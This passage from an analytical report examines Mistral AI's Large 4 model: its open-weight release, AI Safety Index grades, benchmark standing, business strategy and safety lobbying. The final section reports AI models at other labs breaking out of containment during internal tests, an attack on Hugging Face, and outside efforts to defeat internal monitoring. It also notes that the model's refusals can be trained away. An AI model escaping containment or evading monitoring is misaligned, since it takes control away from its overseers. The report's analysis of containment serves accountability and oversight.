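Mistral also disclosed that it had seen people using Large 4 for cyberattacks in its live traffic and was adjusting its safeguards, as Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.) The disclosure counts in Mistral's favor because it shows that the company watches at least some of what happens on its own servers.

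But since 29 October anyone has been able to download Large 4 and run it where Mistral can't monitor it. Maier points out that anyone can also train away the model's refusals, which none of Mistral's refusal figures measures. Mistral can't suspend an abusive user who has a downloaded copy, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with customers of their hosted models. Open weights do allow better containment than a hosted model, because a customer can run them on a machine with no internet connection, but the customer is responsible for doing so.

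### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest independent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. It ranked Mistral, which was not in the previous edition, last of nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

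| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | D− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | F (0.33) |

These grades depend heavily on disclosure. The experts worked mostly from public documents and a company survey, which OpenAI and Anthropic answered but Mistral did not. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices. Mistral's F for governance could reflect either.

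The institute also campaigns against extreme risks from AI and faults Mistral's leaders for playing them down. A company that considers those risks science fiction was unlikely to do well on existential safety. However, Mistral also failed on current harms, an area that includes user privacy and benchmarks of a model's resistance to misuse. People can care about those without believing in superintelligence. The institute told Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks.

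High grades did not guarantee good containment either. When the experts received their evidence in June, Anthropic and OpenAI already had the containment problems that became public in July. The index's indicator for internal monitoring and control is close to Mensch's standard, but it falls under existential safety, where even the leaders got a D+.

The experts also criticized the leaders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasizes their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Mistral hadn't published any such thresholds that it could weaken.

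### The gap with the US laboratories

Now that Large 4 is available, Mensch's claim that the American lead is "not extremely large" is fairly easy to check.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38. 商傳媒 reports that this ranked it 64th among 225 models, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) calls Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China but places it behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

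On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, in which 60 percent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4 fell to 25, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). AI agents write that site's articles, but Maier gives a similar score of 26 for the finished model. Eleven other models with published or promised weights also lost 12 to 16 points, probably because developers had tuned them, deliberately or not, to public test questions.

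| Measure | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index before 27 October (preview) | 38 | 58 |
| Intelligence Index from 27 October (preview) | 25 | 58 |
| Share of blind coding comparisons won against the other model | 22% | 78% |
| Reproducing and patching a real software flaw | 82% | Near zero, because it refuses |

The coding comparison comes from Mistral's own announcement. The evaluation company Surge had people choose between answers without knowing which model had written them. The raters preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese open models but clearly preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4. The French trade publication LeMagIT likewise concluded in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) that Large 4 can't rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

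Mistral is much closer to the frontier in cybersecurity. It reported that Large 4 scored 82 percent on the patching test, the highest of any model. But it also explained that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result shows little about which model is better at hacking. Mistral argues that defenders need a model that will do this work, since they often have to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. That is a fair point, but attackers need the same skill.

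The overall gap is therefore hard to describe as "not extremely large". On the newer index, Large 4 scores less than half as high as Opus 5.5, but index points can't be converted into months of development. Mistral reported that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, from 28 to 41 percent. Mensch's forecast on France Inter that Mistral was only months from catching up could still come true, but Mistral would have to improve considerably faster than its rivals.

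### Mistral's business

Even after raising €3 billion in September, Mistral was worth about a fortieth of the valuation OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped for. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly passed $65 billion. They add that Mistral "can't shake its identity crisis" despite the new funding.

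Mistral can't outspend these competitors, so it offers businesses more control. Companies can download Large 4 for free, modify it and use it commercially, but they must buy a license to sell access to it as a service. Mistral also sells hosted access, its Studio console and Forge, a product customers use to adapt models to their own work. It promises a European deployment that it runs itself under European law.

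*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pitch as aimed at businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. They have some reason to fear this, because in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after its release. Access returned on 1 July, but the episode showed European customers that a foreign government could switch off a tool they depended on, which nobody can do to a model running on the customer's own machines.

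In an October essay titled "Build or surrender", Mensch wrote that Europe pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He warned that without its own frontier models, Europe would get "leftovers". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is among those who think there is more to gain from using frontier models than from building them. If European governments take her view, Mistral could lose political support and perhaps public money.

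His advice to businesses also tends to favor Mistral's products. In *Mistral CEO*, Stan (2026) examined a July post in which Mensch warned that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. She found a real basis for his complaint about data retention. But he offered no evidence for his suggestion that providers use what they learn from customers to choose which of them to compete with, and the argument amounted to a pitch for Mistral's Studio and Forge. On CNBC, he recommended monitoring agents and mentioned that Mistral supplies the tools to do so. His advice may still be good, but he distrusts his rivals' warnings partly because they, too, have something to gain.

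### What a slowdown would cost Mistral

A slowdown limited to the most capable models would help Mistral catch up, so not every slowdown would hurt Mensch's commercial interests. But if he really expects Mistral to reach the frontier within months, such a limit would soon apply to Mistral too.

Mistral's investment plans make a limit on training more threatening. According to Constantin, the company intends to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year and to raise more capital. If it used all of that capacity for another two-month training run, the run would take about 10²⁶ calculations, six times the estimate for Large 4. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by the same figure, so a law with a similar threshold might not affect Mistral this year but could affect it next year. Under a strict cap, Mistral would have paid for processors it couldn't fully use.

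Ordinary compliance, which Mensch called manageable in May, would cost Mistral far less. A slowdown would mainly threaten Mistral's plan to become a frontier laboratory, and probably the price investors will pay for its shares. Mistral could still adapt existing models for its customers.

Mistral itself lobbies for lighter rules. In a white paper on European AI, it asks the EU to remove overlaps between its digital laws and to define the thresholds for systemic risk. It also wants new rules to apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist. Clear standards would help any company that wants to comply, but waiting for them could postpone safety duties for as long as officials argued over a standard. Mistral also proposes a single European platform where companies would report incidents, which might improve safety by making reports easier to file and compare.

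The white paper also asks for research grants, tax credits and measures to increase demand for European AI. These policies would strengthen Mistral's market position, which is what Mistral accuses its rivals of seeking through regulation. George Stigler, whose theory of regulatory capture lies behind much of the criticism of Amodei, counted subsidies among the favors that industries seek from the state. Europe may still have good reasons to adopt such policies, as many governments support industries they consider strategic.

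### Why Mistral is not among the companies with known break-ins

None of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted to in 2026 involved a Mistral model. Mensch might attribute this to better practice, and a little evidence supports him. Mistral has a safety and security team, had outsiders test Large 4 before releasing the weights, and noticed misuse on its own servers. But this evidence doesn't cover how Mistral contains its models during internal tests, when most of the American companies' failures occurred.

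Mistral's models were also less likely to break out. Until October, its flagship was Large 3. Vals AI (2025), which tests models on professional tasks, found that the model struggled across domains and had difficulties working as an agent. A model that has trouble finishing ordinary agent tasks probably can't mount anything like the attack on Hugging Face, even if its developers contain it poorly.

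The number of tests matters too. Anthropic found its first three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mistral had run 5,000 similar tests, with models just as capable and the same mistakes in setting them up. If the runs were independent, the probability of no break-in at all would be

(1 − 1/47,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

On those assumptions, Mistral would have had a 90 percent chance of a clean record even if it was as careless as Anthropic. The true number of its tests could be much larger or smaller, but a laboratory that tests less has fewer opportunities to fail.

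A company may also not know about its own incidents, as Anthropic didn't until it searched its records. The results of a similar search by Mistral, published with the number of runs checked, would be much better evidence than the absence of bad news. A report by outsiders who had tried to defeat Mistral's internal monitoring, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI and Anthropic, would also be much better evidence.

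Less capable models and less disclosure are, for now, the more likely explanation for Mistral's clean record. They would produce the same record whether Mistral's containment was good or bad, so it supports neither a claim that Mistral is more careful than its competitors nor an accusation that it is negligent.

Large 4 will make Mistral's record more informative. The model is good at finding software flaws and can work for hours, so its limitations are less likely to prevent a break-in than Large 3's were. If Mistral avoids break-ins while testing it and its successors, better practice will become a more plausible explanation for their absence. Incidents on customers' machines will be harder to count, because Mistral can't see what people do with the downloaded weights. Under the rule Mensch has defended since 2023, whoever was running the model would be mainly responsible for those incidents.
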